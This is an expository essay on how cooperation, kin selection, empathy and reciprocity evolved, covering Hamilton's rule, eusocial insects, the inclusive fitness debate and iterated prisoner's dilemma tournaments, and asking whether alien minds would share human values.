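# How cooperation and empathy evolved, and whether other evolved minds would share them

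## The question, and the ideas needed to ask it

Human beings help their relatives, trade favours, punish cheats and feel for one another. Evolutionary theory explains much of this by showing how such behaviour helped human ancestors, or their relatives, to leave descendants. Because these explanations depend on particular facts about how those ancestors lived, they leave open whether an intelligent species with a different history, on a distant branch of life or on another planet, would cooperate and care as humans do. Biologists have evidence that bears on the answer. The answer also matters to philosophers, because if human values depend on accidents of ancestry, it may be harder to say why anyone should trust them.

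Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871, revised 1874), made two claims that still frame the subject. He thought it highly probable that any animal with well-marked social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as the human one. He also argued that this conscience need not match ours, and used hive-bees as his example. Worker bees kill their brother drones, and queens kill daughter queens. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions, Darwin wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

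Darwin argued for the first claim in steps. Social instincts lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, feel some sympathy for them and do them services. A powerful intellect then gives the animal memories it cannot shut out. Hunger or anger fades once satisfied and is hard to recall vividly, whereas the social instinct is always present. An animal that gave way to a passing desire will therefore later compare the two and feel the misery that any thwarted instinct leaves behind. Darwin's example was the mother swallow, who sometimes deserts her nestlings in late autumn when the urge to migrate wins out. He thought that if she had the mental power to keep picturing her young dying of cold, she would feel an agony of remorse at the end of her journey. Language then lets the community say how each member ought to act, and habit strengthens all of these influences.

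The part about regret applies to any lasting instinct, whatever behavior it drives, which is why Darwin could grant a conscience to the bee. The part about language also requires sympathy, because public opinion guides only an animal that cares what its fellows think. Darwin traced this concern to sympathy, which he called the foundation-stone of the social instinct. A species that cooperated closely without sympathy might therefore regret its lapses but be indifferent to blame. Darwin did not consider that case, and he left insects out when he surveyed sympathy among animals. He also had only one clear example to work from, since he held that only humans can be ranked with certainty as moral beings.

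In the first edition of *The Descent of Man*, Darwin wrote only of "social instincts". In the second, he added that these include the affections between parents and young. He believed the pleasure of company had probably grown from those affections. An intelligent animal that never met its parents would lack that starting point.

Lillehammer observes in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* that Darwin's hive-bee passage does not distinguish between a change in the imaginary people's circumstances and a change in their inner nature. Moving human children into a hive would test the effects of upbringing. The relevant case here is a species whose instincts had evolved in a hive. The passage alarmed Victorian critics and anticipated later arguments that evolution undermines moral belief.

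### Helping, with or without a motive

Natural selection requires only that the members of a population differ, that they pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and that some of these inherited differences affect how many offspring they leave. Over generations, the variants that leave more offspring become more common. The process has no foresight, and a trait won't spread just because it benefits the species, so helpful behaviour is puzzling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys, whose alarm calls warn the group but draw a predator's attention to the caller. A monkey that keeps quiet still benefits from other monkeys' warnings without taking the risk, so, other things being equal, silence should spread.

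Biologists therefore define cooperation by what selection has favoured. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, count a behaviour as cooperation if it benefits another individual and natural selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. The second condition excludes behaviours that benefit others only by accident. Elephant dung feeds and houses dung beetles, but elephants would produce it even if there were no beetles, so producing it is not cooperation.

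Cooperation in this sense does not require a mind, since bacteria cooperate. Many secrete molecules that scavenge iron, which neighbouring cells can also use. The standard test compares a strain that makes such a substance with one that does not. If the trait is cooperative, the producers should grow better than the non-producers when each strain grows alone, because the whole group benefits. When the two grow together, the non-producers should grow better, because they benefit without spending resources on making the substance. Researchers have run such experiments on several bacterial species.

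Much cooperation benefits the individual that performs it. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) follows the biologist W. D. Hamilton in classifying social behaviour by its effect on the lifetime reproduction of the actor and the recipient. Behaviour that raises both is mutual benefit, and behaviour that lowers both is spite. Selfishness raises the actor's reproduction and lowers the recipient's, while biological altruism lowers the actor's and raises the recipient's, whatever the motive. Two animals that take turns helping each other are cooperating, but neither is an altruist in this sense if both reproduce more over their lifetimes as a result.

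A sterile worker ant is. The Brains Blog's *1. Altruism in nature* describes a Brazilian species, *Forelius pusillus*, in which some workers seal the nest from the outside each evening and die in the cold. One might object that a sterile ant has no reproduction to give up. But the sterility is itself the cost, measured against an ant that had grown up to breed. (Usage varies. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, for instance, applies "cooperation" to any behaviour that benefits someone else and "altruism" to a willingness to give up payoffs.)

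The definition doesn't require the ant to want to help. Why a behaviour evolved is a separate question from what triggers it in the living animal, and since a 1961 paper by the biologist Ernst Mayr the two answers have usually been called the ultimate and proximate causes. For example, black-headed gulls remove broken eggshells from their nests, and this behaviour has two correct explanations, neither of which can replace the other. According to West and colleagues, the ultimate cause is that predators then have more trouble finding the chicks. The proximate cause is that a gull tends to pick up objects that are pale or egg-coloured, frilly at the edge and as light as a feather.

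The same goes for people. Brain-imaging studies have linked punishing uncooperative partners to activity in the dorsal striatum, a region involved in reward. So people punish partly because it satisfies them, but that doesn't explain why human brains evolved to find it satisfying. Empathy and conscience are also proximate causes. They are at least part of how humans come to cooperate, and another species might cooperate just as reliably through a quite different mechanism.

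### Feeling, caring and following rules

The vocabulary for feelings is less settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, the word "empathy" entered English in 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener used it to translate the German *Einfühlung*. Earlier writers used "sympathy" for several things that psychologists now distinguish, so Darwin's "sympathy" may cover more than one of them.

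Emotional contagion, the simplest of them, means catching another's emotional state without necessarily knowing that the state is theirs. When one newborn in a nursery cries, others start crying. Their distress is real, but a newborn cannot properly tell its own distress from its neighbour's, and its crying helps nobody. A worker ant, by contrast, devotes itself entirely to helping others but may feel nothing.

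Empathy is sharing or understanding what another feels. Unlike emotional contagion, it involves some awareness that the feeling is someone else's. It can be affective, when the observer feels some of the emotion, or cognitive, when the observer only understands it. A torturer may have plenty of cognitive empathy and use knowledge of what hurts and what the victim dreads most to torture more effectively.

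The torturer lacks sympathy, a motive to improve another's condition for that other's sake. Affective empathy sometimes seems to supply this motive, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the link as contingent. An observer overwhelmed by another's pain may feel mainly personal distress, a wish to end their own discomfort, which they could satisfy just as well by leaving the room as by helping. Sympathy may also arise without any shared feeling, from recognizing that someone is in need. Finding affective empathy in another species would therefore not establish that it has sympathy, or the reverse.

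Sympathy also differs from obedience to a social norm, a rule of conduct that group members uphold through their reactions to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives examples ranging from bans on theft to rules about how close to stand in conversation. People notice and react when a speaker stands a little too close, even though hardly anyone suffers from it.

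A norm can even demand cruelty. Darwin repeated a colonial magistrate's story about an Aboriginal man in West Australia whose wife had died of disease. The man believed he owed it to her to kill a woman of a distant tribe, but the magistrate forbade it. The man grew thin, could not rest, and eventually disappeared. He came back in good health more than a year later, and another wife said he had done the killing. The story is second-hand and comes from a hostile setting, so it is weak evidence about the man or his people, but it clearly illustrates how guilt can enforce a rule that sympathy for the victim would forbid.

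Whether other animals have norms depends partly on what following a norm requires. If minds store rules only as sentences in a natural language, then infants and animals without language have none. On other accounts, a species could have norms before it had words. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, for example, has proposed that norms guide behaviour through the kind of mental model that guides skilled action.

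### Two kinds of convergence

Species can resemble each other because they inherited a trait from a common ancestor (homology) or because the trait evolved separately in each lineage (convergent evolution). Whales show both. Whales and fish separately evolved tails for swimming, but a whale's flukes lie flat and beat up and down, while a fish's tail fin stands upright and beats from side to side. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, points out that the flat arrangement has no special advantage where whales live. Whales descend from land mammals that ran by bending the spine up and down, and selection adapted the motion they already had. That motion is a homology between whales and their relatives on land, and an example of evolutionary contingency, the dependence of an outcome on historical events that could easily have gone otherwise. Whether other evolved minds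 would share human empathy depends largely on whether empathy is more like having a tail to swim with or more like having a flat one.

Convergence of values, in which different minds come to value the same things, is distinct from convergent evolution. West and Griffin note that soybean plants cut off resources to root nodules whose bacteria fail to supply nitrogen. Humans also withhold benefits from partners who do not contribute. These similar behaviors evolved separately, but they do not show a convergence of values, because soybeans do not value anything. Values might converge without convergent evolution if two species with very different instincts came to agree by thinking or by talking to each other.

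In reply to Darwin's hive-bee passage, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that a superior bee would surely "aspire to a milder solution" to the problem of overpopulation. Darwin answered that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls, so there was little reason to expect gentleness from the bee. His answer is evidence against the idea that intelligence by itself makes customs milder, but it leaves open whether longer reflection would. Darwin himself believed that reason had widened human sympathy over time.

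### Four questions

"Would they be like us?" is therefore too coarse a question. It contains at least four, and the answers may differ.

Would other intelligent species cooperate? There is some reason to think so, because even bacteria cooperate, which shows how little cooperation requires. But Darwin's prediction covered only animals that were already social, so it would not apply to an intelligent species whose members lived and hunted alone.

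As the ants suggest, cooperation does not guarantee that they would feel for one another. Darwin's evidence from social mammals and birds was mixed. He had reports of crows feeding blind companions, but he also knew of herds that drove out or gored their wounded, and of cows that stared at a dying companion, apparently without pity.

Would other evolved minds extend help or feeling to outsiders? Darwin thought that social instincts never reach all the members of a species, and he described early human morality as limited to the tribe. In his account, as tribes merged into nations, people needed only "the simplest reason" to see that they should extend their sympathies to fellow citizens they had never met. After that, only an artificial barrier kept those sympathies from reaching the rest of humanity and, eventually, other animals, though he conceded that the barrier takes a long time to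 fall. His account covers only humans, and it assumes that they already had sympathy to extend.

Whether moral hive-bees would share our values depends on how one describes a value. Darwin wrote to John Morley on 14 April 1871 that among such bees the principle of acting for the good of the community would "still have held sovereign sway". Described that way, bees and humans share a principle and differ only in the duties they draw from it. But Darwin also wrote that social instincts, with the help of intellect and habit, lead naturally to the golden rule of treating others as one would wish to be treated. A worker bee who applied this rule to killing her brothers would have to ask whether she would accept death in their place. She might say yes if she cared only about the good of the hive. If she also cared about her own life, the golden rule would conflict with the good of the hive.

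## Helping relatives

A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call takes a risk, and its silent neighbours benefit. If those neighbours are its relatives, they are likely to carry copies of its genes, including any that made it call. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton worked out how much this helps such genes spread. His answer is still the main explanation of biological altruism, and parts of it should hold wherever anything evolves.

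### Hamilton's rule

Biologists often explain Hamilton's idea from a gene's point of view, which means counting copies of a gene instead of counting animals. Suppose a new variant of a gene makes its carriers more likely to help their siblings. A helper has fewer offspring, so some copies of the variant are lost, but the sibling has more offspring, and some of them carry the variant too. The variant spreads if helping adds more copies than it removes.

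Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors helping a relative when rb > c. The cost, c, is the number of offspring the helper gives up over its lifetime, and the benefit, b, is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, is how much more likely than chance the two are to share a gene through common descent.

Full siblings have the same parents, so whichever parent gave the helper a rare variant had one chance in two of also giving it to the sibling, and r is 1/2. For a half sibling, there is one chance in two that the variant came from the parent they share, and one in two that this parent also gave it to the half sibling. Multiplying the two gives an r of 1/4. For a first cousin, the variant must have come from the helper's parent who is related to the cousin, that parent's sibling must also carry it, and the sibling must have passed it to the cousin. Each step has a probability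 of 1/2, so r is 1/8.

Suppose helping leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more. For a full sibling, rb is 1.5, which is more than the one offspring lost, so the variant spreads. For a half sibling rb is only 0.75, and for a cousin 0.375, so a variant for helping them would die out. For the variant to spread, the benefit would have to exceed two offspring for a full sibling, four for a half sibling and eight for a cousin.

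Between strangers, r is zero even when a variant is common, because r measures only how much more likely than chance they are to share it. If nine animals in ten carry the variant, a stranger probably does too, but an animal that helps strangers at random helps carriers and non-carriers in proportion to their numbers. Its help therefore does not change the variant's share of the population, and the helper still reproduces less than it otherwise would.

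Selection tends to increase what Hamilton called inclusive fitness, which combines an individual's own reproduction with its effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by r. This is easy to miscalculate, as Wild and West (2026) show with full siblings in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*. An altruist's siblings often carry the same variant and help the altruist in return. If one counts both the help it gives and the extra help it gets, selection seems to favor altruism whenever b > c. The correct condition is b/2 > c. If the benefit is 1.5 and the cost is 1, altruism will disappear, although the mistaken condition implies that it will spread.

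Measuring b and c in wild animals can take years. Bourke (2014), in *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution*, collected 12 field studies that measured them or supplied the data to do so. In ten of them, helpers gave up offspring of their own. The rule held in five of these, including one on wild turkeys, in which a male helps a related dominant male to court females instead of displaying alone. In three others it held only in some years or in groups of some sizes. Among the females of one paper wasp, for example, it held for joining another's nest in small groups in 1978 but not in 1977, when a drought seems to have made shared nests less productive. One study had a neutral result. In the last, on a sweat bee, workers lost more than they gained, possibly because queens manipulated them into helping. Twelve studies are not many, and most concern the rearing of young, but they show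 that close kinship is not enough unless the help benefits relatives enough to make up for what the helper loses.

### Knowing who is related

An animal can favour its relatives without recognizing them. If young animals settle near their birthplace, their neighbours will mostly be kin, so help given to any neighbour will mostly go to relatives. Other animals discriminate between kin and non-kin. Tiger salamander larvae sometimes eat one another, and Bourke describes evidence that cannibals gain by not eating their own kin. He also notes that such discrimination evolves only where it brings a benefit, not wherever relatives interact.

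Animals cannot inspect each other's genes, so they rely on cues to recognize relatives. Many birds feed whatever chick is begging in their nest. Ants tell nestmates from intruders by the scent of the waxy coating on their bodies. Ground squirrel pups that share a burrow early in life later treat one another as siblings. A cue can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. If four in five of the animals it picks out are full siblings and the rest are unrelated, average relatedness is 0.4, and natural selection favors helping when the benefit is more than two and a half times the cost.

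Each of these cues can misfire. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed her own eggs out of the nest. Some ants steal pupae from other species' colonies, and the workers that emerge take on the scent of the raiders' nest and work for the raiders. Ground squirrel pups accept a foster sibling placed in their burrow by a researcher. The same sort of error may underlie some of what people most admire, such as the full love that people who raise an adopted baby usually come to feel for the child. A response that evolved because the babies in people's care were usually their own would produce that love whether or not the child was related. Kin selection, which is selection that works through relatives, explains why the response exists but does not restrict it to kin.

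### The arithmetic of ants and bees

Sterile workers, which help others breed, are the extreme case of biological altruism. Species that have them, called eusocial species, are especially common among ants, bees and wasps. These insects also determine sex in an unusual way, called haplodiploidy. Fertilized eggs become females, which have two sets of chromosomes, while unfertilized eggs become males, which have only one set, from the mother. Because a male has only one set to pass on, all his daughters receive identical genes from him.

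A female gets half her genes from her father, and a full sister is certain to share those. She gets the other half from her mother, and a full sister has a one in two chance of sharing each of those. Her relatedness to a full sister is therefore 1/2 + 1/4, or 3/4. A brother has no father, so he can share only her maternal genes, each with a one in two chance, and her relatedness to him is 1/4. Her relatedness to her own sons and daughters is the usual 1/2.

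A female would thus seem to do better by raising sisters than daughters. Hamilton suggested that this was why eusociality is so common in these insects and why their helpers are always female (Rautiala, Helanterä and Puurtinen 2019, *Extended haplodiploidy hypothesis*). The idea was attractive because a single fact about chromosomes appeared to explain some very unusual behaviour.

The advantage disappears once brothers are counted. Kreider and Pen explain in *The evolution of eusociality* that a helper who raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers has an average relatedness to them of (3/4 + 1/4)/2, or 1/2, the same as to her own offspring. Raising mostly sisters doesn't restore the advantage when all helpers do it. If the whole population produces three females for every male, each male fathers on average three times as many offspring as a female bears. A brother is then worth 3 × 1/4,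 or 3/4, the same as a sister. But a helper's own sons are also worth three times as much, so the average value of her own offspring, in the same mix of sexes, rises to 3/4 too. Kreider and Pen accept that haplodiploidy can favour helping in combination with other traits, such as a life cycle with two broods a year.

The distribution of eusociality also fits the original idea poorly. Termites have sterile workers of both sexes but are not haplodiploid, and many haplodiploid species never evolved workers.

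### One mother and one father

Biologists now favour lifetime monogamy, in which the founding female only ever mates with one male, as the condition under which such helping evolved. Her daughters are then as closely related to their siblings, on average, as they would be to their own young (1/2), in termites as well as bees. Selection therefore favours a daughter staying to help if she can raise even slightly more young at home than alone. A guarded nest may make this possible, because others can go on raising the young if she dies while foraging.

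If the mother mates with two males who father equal shares of the brood, a daughter's average relatedness to her siblings falls to 3/8, and she must add four siblings for every three offspring she gives up. With many fathers, the average approaches 1/4, and she must add two siblings for each offspring. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma therefore proposed that lineages had to pass through a "monogamy window", a period when each female mated with only one male for life, to evolve permanent worker castes.

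Hughes and three colleagues (2008) tested the link between mating and eusociality in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*. They gathered mating records for 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants, covering eight of the nine lineages in which these insects separately evolved eusociality, and used the family tree to infer how the ancestors had mated. In all eight, ancestral females mated with a single male. Multiple mating evolved later, and high levels of it occur only where workers can no longer mate and so cannot go back to breeding on their own. A honeybee queen has many mates, but her workers still stay with the colony. They also destroy many of one another's eggs. Scattered evidence from other eusocial animals, including termites and snapping shrimps, mostly points the same way.

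The result counts against E. O. Wilson's rival view that groups form because living together is advantageous, with close kinship only a by-product. But Wilson objected, according to Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, that the data left out many lineages that never became eusocial. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* explains why this omission weakens the result: if most species in this branch of the insects were monogamous anyway, the eusocial ones would have had monogamous ancestors even if monogamy made no difference. The same method could also "show" that haplodiploidy is essential, because all of these lineages have it. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not tell whether monogamy came before eusociality or arose with it.

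Birds and mammals are useful for testing the link between monogamy and helping, because many of their species are promiscuous and many do not breed cooperatively. In the comparative studies that Bourke reviews, helping at the nest or den is associated with low promiscuity in birds and with monogamy in mammals. These associations are harder to attribute to shared ancestry than one found only in a single group of insects.

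Theorists disagree about whether monogamy is strictly necessary. In simulations from *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation* (Nonacs 2011), helping often spread faster when females mated with several males, because a larger and more varied set of fathers made it more likely that at least one offspring would become a helper. In *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, Davies and Gardner (2018) revisited a different model that had found no consistent effect of monogamy on worker sterility, and reached the conclusion in their title after allowing for genes with intermediate effects. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* presents a model built on data from paper wasps that suggests how both sides could be partly right. In that model, eusociality could evolve under double or even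 triple mating if colonies grew fast enough, but at the growth rate measured in the wasps it could start only under single mating.

Part of the disagreement is about what the hypothesis is meant to explain. In *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, Boomsma (2025) insists that it covers only permanent castes, fixed before adulthood, and not animals that help for a season and may breed later. Monogamy is then a strong advantage for flexible helpers and may be a requirement for lifelong sterile castes, although the evidence comes from a modest number of origins on one planet.

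### The dispute over inclusive fitness

In 2010 Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson attacked inclusive fitness theory as a whole in *The Evolution of Eusociality*. Wilson had been one of the theory's main champions, but he told The New York Times (2010) that over the years it "was getting tattered". The three argued that it works only under restrictive assumptions, such as that animals interact in pairs and that the effects of helping simply add up. They held that ordinary models of natural selection that specify the population's structure were simpler and better, and that decades of measuring relatedness had taught biologists little. They also stressed that haplodiploid and clonal species are very common while eusocial ones are rare, and they gave more weight to a nest worth defending as a cause of eusociality.

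In 2011, 137 biologists signed a collective reply, Abbot, Abe and colleagues' *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*. They argued that inclusive fitness theory is derived from standard population genetics and divides natural selection into effects on an individual's own reproduction and effects on its relatives' reproduction. They attributed the restrictive assumptions to particular models, not to the theory. They readily conceded the point about haplodiploidy because specialists already thought it was of minor importance.

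Their best evidence was the theory's record in predicting how animals divide investment between sons and daughters. There it has explained up to 96 per cent of the variation between species and 66 per cent within species, against an average of 5.4 per cent for studies in ecology and evolution generally. The comparison somewhat overstates the theory's success, because it sets the best results in one field against the average of many. Even so, the results show that biologists have learned something from the theory.

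The biological part of the dispute has since narrowed. In *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, Liao, Rong and Queller (2015) reworked the 2010 model and concluded that it neither refuted kin selection nor offered new insights. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, accused them of distorting the model. In *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) understood Nowak and Allen to be saying that relatedness does matter, but that where it is uniformly high, other factors decide which species become eusocial. They replied that this follows from Hamilton's rule, because if r is the same everywhere, the outcome must depend on differences in b and c.

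The mathematical part of the debate continues, and it concerns what b and c mean. Suppose two animals that help each other get a bonus that neither could produce alone. The benefit of helping then depends on how many others help, so no single number for b describes it. The usual remedy is to fit a straight line to data on who helped and who reproduced, and call its slopes b and c. With b and c defined this way, Hamilton's rule is always true. But Allen (2025) points out in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that the fitting requires already knowing whether the trait increased, so the rule predicts nothing new.

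van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, shows how misleading the slopes can be. He generated artificial data in which reproduction depended on the square of a genetic score and had no linear component. A straight-line fit nevertheless returned a linear effect of 0.984, and the equation built on it still balanced exactly. He concludes that there are many Hamilton-like rules, all equally general, and that each is informative only when it matches how fitness really works in the species at hand.

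Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, had already proposed a similar settlement, in which researchers use the statistical version to organize research and not to make predictions, but the argument continues. Fromhage and Jennions recently claimed that under inclusive fitness, none of a termite queen's offspring count toward her fitness, because she could not have produced them without workers. They proposed a replacement called folk inclusive fitness. Wild and West answered in November 2026 that the theory excludes only offspring that result from unusual help, and still counts those that result from the help every queen receives. A queen who swapped places with a worker related to her by 1/2 would lose, say, 100 offspring of her own and gain the equivalent of 50, so selection favours being the queen.

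Help that reduces the helper's own reproductive success can spread when it goes disproportionately to others who carry the same inherited tendency. Researchers still disagree about how to express this mathematically when benefits combine in complicated ways, but the answer makes little difference to the question of other evolved minds.

### Life with other genetics

That condition requires only that offspring inherit tendencies from their parents and that help reaches others who share those tendencies more often than it would by chance, so it does not depend on DNA. The fractions 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, however, come from a particular system of sexual reproduction and would change under a different one.

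Some evolutionary biologists go further and argue that complex life anywhere must involve extreme cooperation. On Earth, complexity has grown through what they call major transitions, in which individuals that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into genomes, two kinds of microbe formed the complex cell, cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Each step needed something that nearly eliminated conflict between the parts. A human body grows from one cell, so the sperm or eggs that a skin cell helps support carry the same genes it does. Slime moulds can assemble from cells of different lineages, which allows cheats to spread and limits division of labour. Unrelated partners can also make the transition if neither can reproduce without the other, as happened with mitochondria, which descend from bacteria and supply our cells with energy. If this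 argument is right, a complex alien would be made up of former individuals nested within one another, with some mechanism at every level to align their interests.

The reasoning is persuasive about cooperation within an organism, though it would fail if a single replicator could build specialized organs on its own. But leopards hunt alone even though each leopard's cells cooperate almost perfectly. Unless the intelligent alien were itself a colony, we could infer little from its anatomy about how it treated its neighbours.

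The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum is more cautious about kinship. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien*, he says he expects animals on any planet to cooperate where both sides gain. But much cooperation on Earth comes from relatedness, and "we don't know what aliens have for genes". If aliens are related in some completely different way, he says, their social lives may be completely different too.

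Kin selection would work differently in a species that reproduces by cloning. Within a clone r is 1, so Hamilton's rule becomes b > c, and selection would favour giving up one offspring whenever a clone-mate would gain more than one. A sister's child would count for as much as one's own, so selection would not favour parents who preferred their own children. Toward members of other clones r would be about zero. Human relatedness falls gradually from siblings to cousins to strangers, but here it would drop straight from complete to almost nothing. This arithmetic is sound, but what it implies for psychology is speculative. If such a species became intelligent, it might find human favouritism toward one's own children hard to understand and have no feeling for outsiders.

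Many aphids reproduce by cloning, yet only about 50 species are eusocial, which suggests that high relatedness is not enough. In the genus *Pemphigus*, Bourke reports, clones mix both in species with eusocial colonies and in species without them, and maximum relatedness does not predict which species become eusocial. Defence against predators does predict it, and living in galls, the hollow growths that aphids induce on plants, may help, since a gall gives its occupants something to guard. An aphid with nothing to defend may have no way to help its neighbours much, even if it shares all its genes with them.

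At the other extreme is a species that scatters its eggs in the sea and never meets its young. If currents mix the larvae thoroughly, neighbours are rarely related, so rb is close to zero and help can spread only if it benefits the helper. Kin selection could still begin to act if siblings drifted together and could recognize one another. Tiger salamanders do not raise their young either, yet their larvae evolved a reluctance to eat their siblings, though this is a much more limited kind of help than feeding them.

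## Repeated dealings, reputation and choice of partners

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that helping an unrelated neighbour often benefits the helper, because the neighbour may later return the help. He imagined a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying unless a passer-by jumps in to save him, at a one-in-twenty risk of dying himself. If the two later swap roles and the first man jumps in, each has traded a one-in-two chance of dying for about a one-in-ten chance. Trivers called such exchanges reciprocal altruism, although they count as mutual benefit in Hamilton's classification.

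But once the first man is safe, he can refuse to return the favour. He then benefits from being rescued without taking the risk of rescuing anyone else, and if his ingratitude is heritable, selection will favour it. Trivers thought that gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats evolved in humans largely to deal with this problem.

### The donation game

Game theorists model the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to inform on the other. In its simplest version, the donation game, each of two players decides whether to give up an amount, c, so that the other gains a larger amount, b. Neither knows what the other will choose. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the payoffs in general form, and the table adds their values when b is 3 offspring and c is 1.

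| Payoff to the first player | Second player helps | Second player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First player helps | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| First player refuses | b = 3 | 0 |

The first player gets 1 more by refusing to help, or "defecting", than by helping, whatever the second player does. The same is true for the second, so both refuse and get nothing, although each would have got 2 if both had helped. Evolution leads to the same result without anyone reasoning about it. In a population where players meet at random and only once, defectors leave more offspring than helpers, and helping dies out.

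Repeated meetings can change this. Suppose that after each round there is a probability w that the same two players will meet again, which makes the expected number of rounds 1/(1 − w). A player using the strategy called tit-for-tat helps in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the partner did last. Two such players help each other every time, so each expects a total of (b − c)/(1 − w). A constant defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gets b in the first round and nothing after that. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a defector therefore does no better than the others if

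(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c ≥ b − wb, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness.

Suppose help is worth b = 3 to the partner and takes c = 1 from the helper. Against a tit-for-tat partner, tit-for-tat does at least as well as constant defection only if the probability w of another round is at least 1/3. If w is 0.2, a pair meets 1.25 times on average, so a tit-for-tat player expects 2.5 and a defector gets 3. At 1/3 they both get 3. If w is 0.9, a pair meets ten times on average, and the tit-for-tat player expects 20 while the defector still gets 3. A player could also refuse once and then make amends by helping in the next round. It would save c when it refused but lose b in the next round, when its partner retaliated. Since the next round comes only with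 probability w, this also gains nothing when wb is at least c.

Constant defection is also stable, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 in its first meeting with each of them and gets nothing back. With w at 0.9, it gains 20 from another tit-for-tat player, so the strategy can spread when rare if more than one in 21 of its partners also use it. Relatives who settle near one another could easily supply that many. Kin selection may therefore have started exchanges that repeated meetings later kept going among unrelated animals.

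### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited people to submit programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players helped in a round, each got 3 points, and if both refused, each got 1. If only one helped, the helper got 0 and the other got 5. Every program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and Axelrod ranked them by average score. The first tournament drew 14 entries. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won and was among the simplest.

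Axelrod published the result and invited entries for a second tournament, which had 63 strategies, and tit-for-tat won again. The second tournament corrected a weakness of the first, in which every match had the same fixed length. Players who know which round is last have no reason to help in it, so they also have no reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the start. In the second tournament, Axelrod used five match lengths that the players did not know.

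Tit-for-tat won without ever outscoring a partner, since it refuses to cooperate only after its partner has refused. It won because it did well with many different partners, while other strategies did badly against each other. Axelrod credited its success to being "nice" (never the first to refuse), quick to retaliate, quick to forgive, free of envy and easy to understand.

The code that ran the second tournament is lost, but the programs entered in it survive. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got them working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won 31 per cent. The field suited tit-for-tat unusually well, because many entrants knew how it had done in the first tournament and wrote programs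 that would cooperate with it. On average, the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds.

In a larger tournament of 272 strategies, programs trained by machine learning took most of the top places and seemed to profit by exploiting weaker players. Borufsen's strategy came 16th, the highest of the original entries. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that conditional help can succeed among many kinds of player, but not that evolution would settle on tit-for-tat in particular.

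### Mistakes and extortion

Real animals make mistakes, and tit-for-tat copes with them badly. Suppose that two tit-for-tat players have been helping each other and one refuses by accident. In the next round the partner retaliates, while the first player copies the partner's earlier help. Then the first player retaliates, and they keep taking turns to refuse until another accident breaks the pattern. In the donation game above, each now averages 1 a round instead of 2. When Knight and colleagues gave every move in Axelrod's tournament a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, the average rate of helping fell from 75 to 65 per cent. Borufsen's program, which had ways of ending such cycles of retaliation, came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat.

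One remedy is to forgive some refusals at random, but too much forgiveness encourages cheating. In a long game, a player who refuses once saves c, and loses b in the next round unless the partner forgives. Cheating therefore brings no gain on average as long as the partner forgives with a probability of no more than 1 − c/b, which is two-thirds when b is 3 and c is 1.

Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, which means repeating the last move after a good result and changing it after a bad one. When both players use it, a player who refuses by accident does well and refuses again, while the other does badly and switches to refusing. Both now get nothing, so both switch back to helping. But a constant defector can exploit this strategy, because a player using it tries helping again after every round of mutual refusal.

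Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player in the repeated game can force an unfair share on a partner who is free to respond. Most work over the previous three decades had assumed this was impossible. Consider a player who helps with a probability of 0.8 after both have helped, 0.3 after only it has helped, 0.5 after only the partner has helped, and never after both have refused. In a long donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, these probabilities guarantee that it earns twice as much as its partner, whatever the partner does. A partner who always refuses ends up with nothing, while one who always helps averages about 1.14 a round and leaves the first player with about 2.29. A partner who simply adjusts its behaviour to earn more will therefore learn to help every time, although it earns little more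 than half of what it would from a fair exchange.

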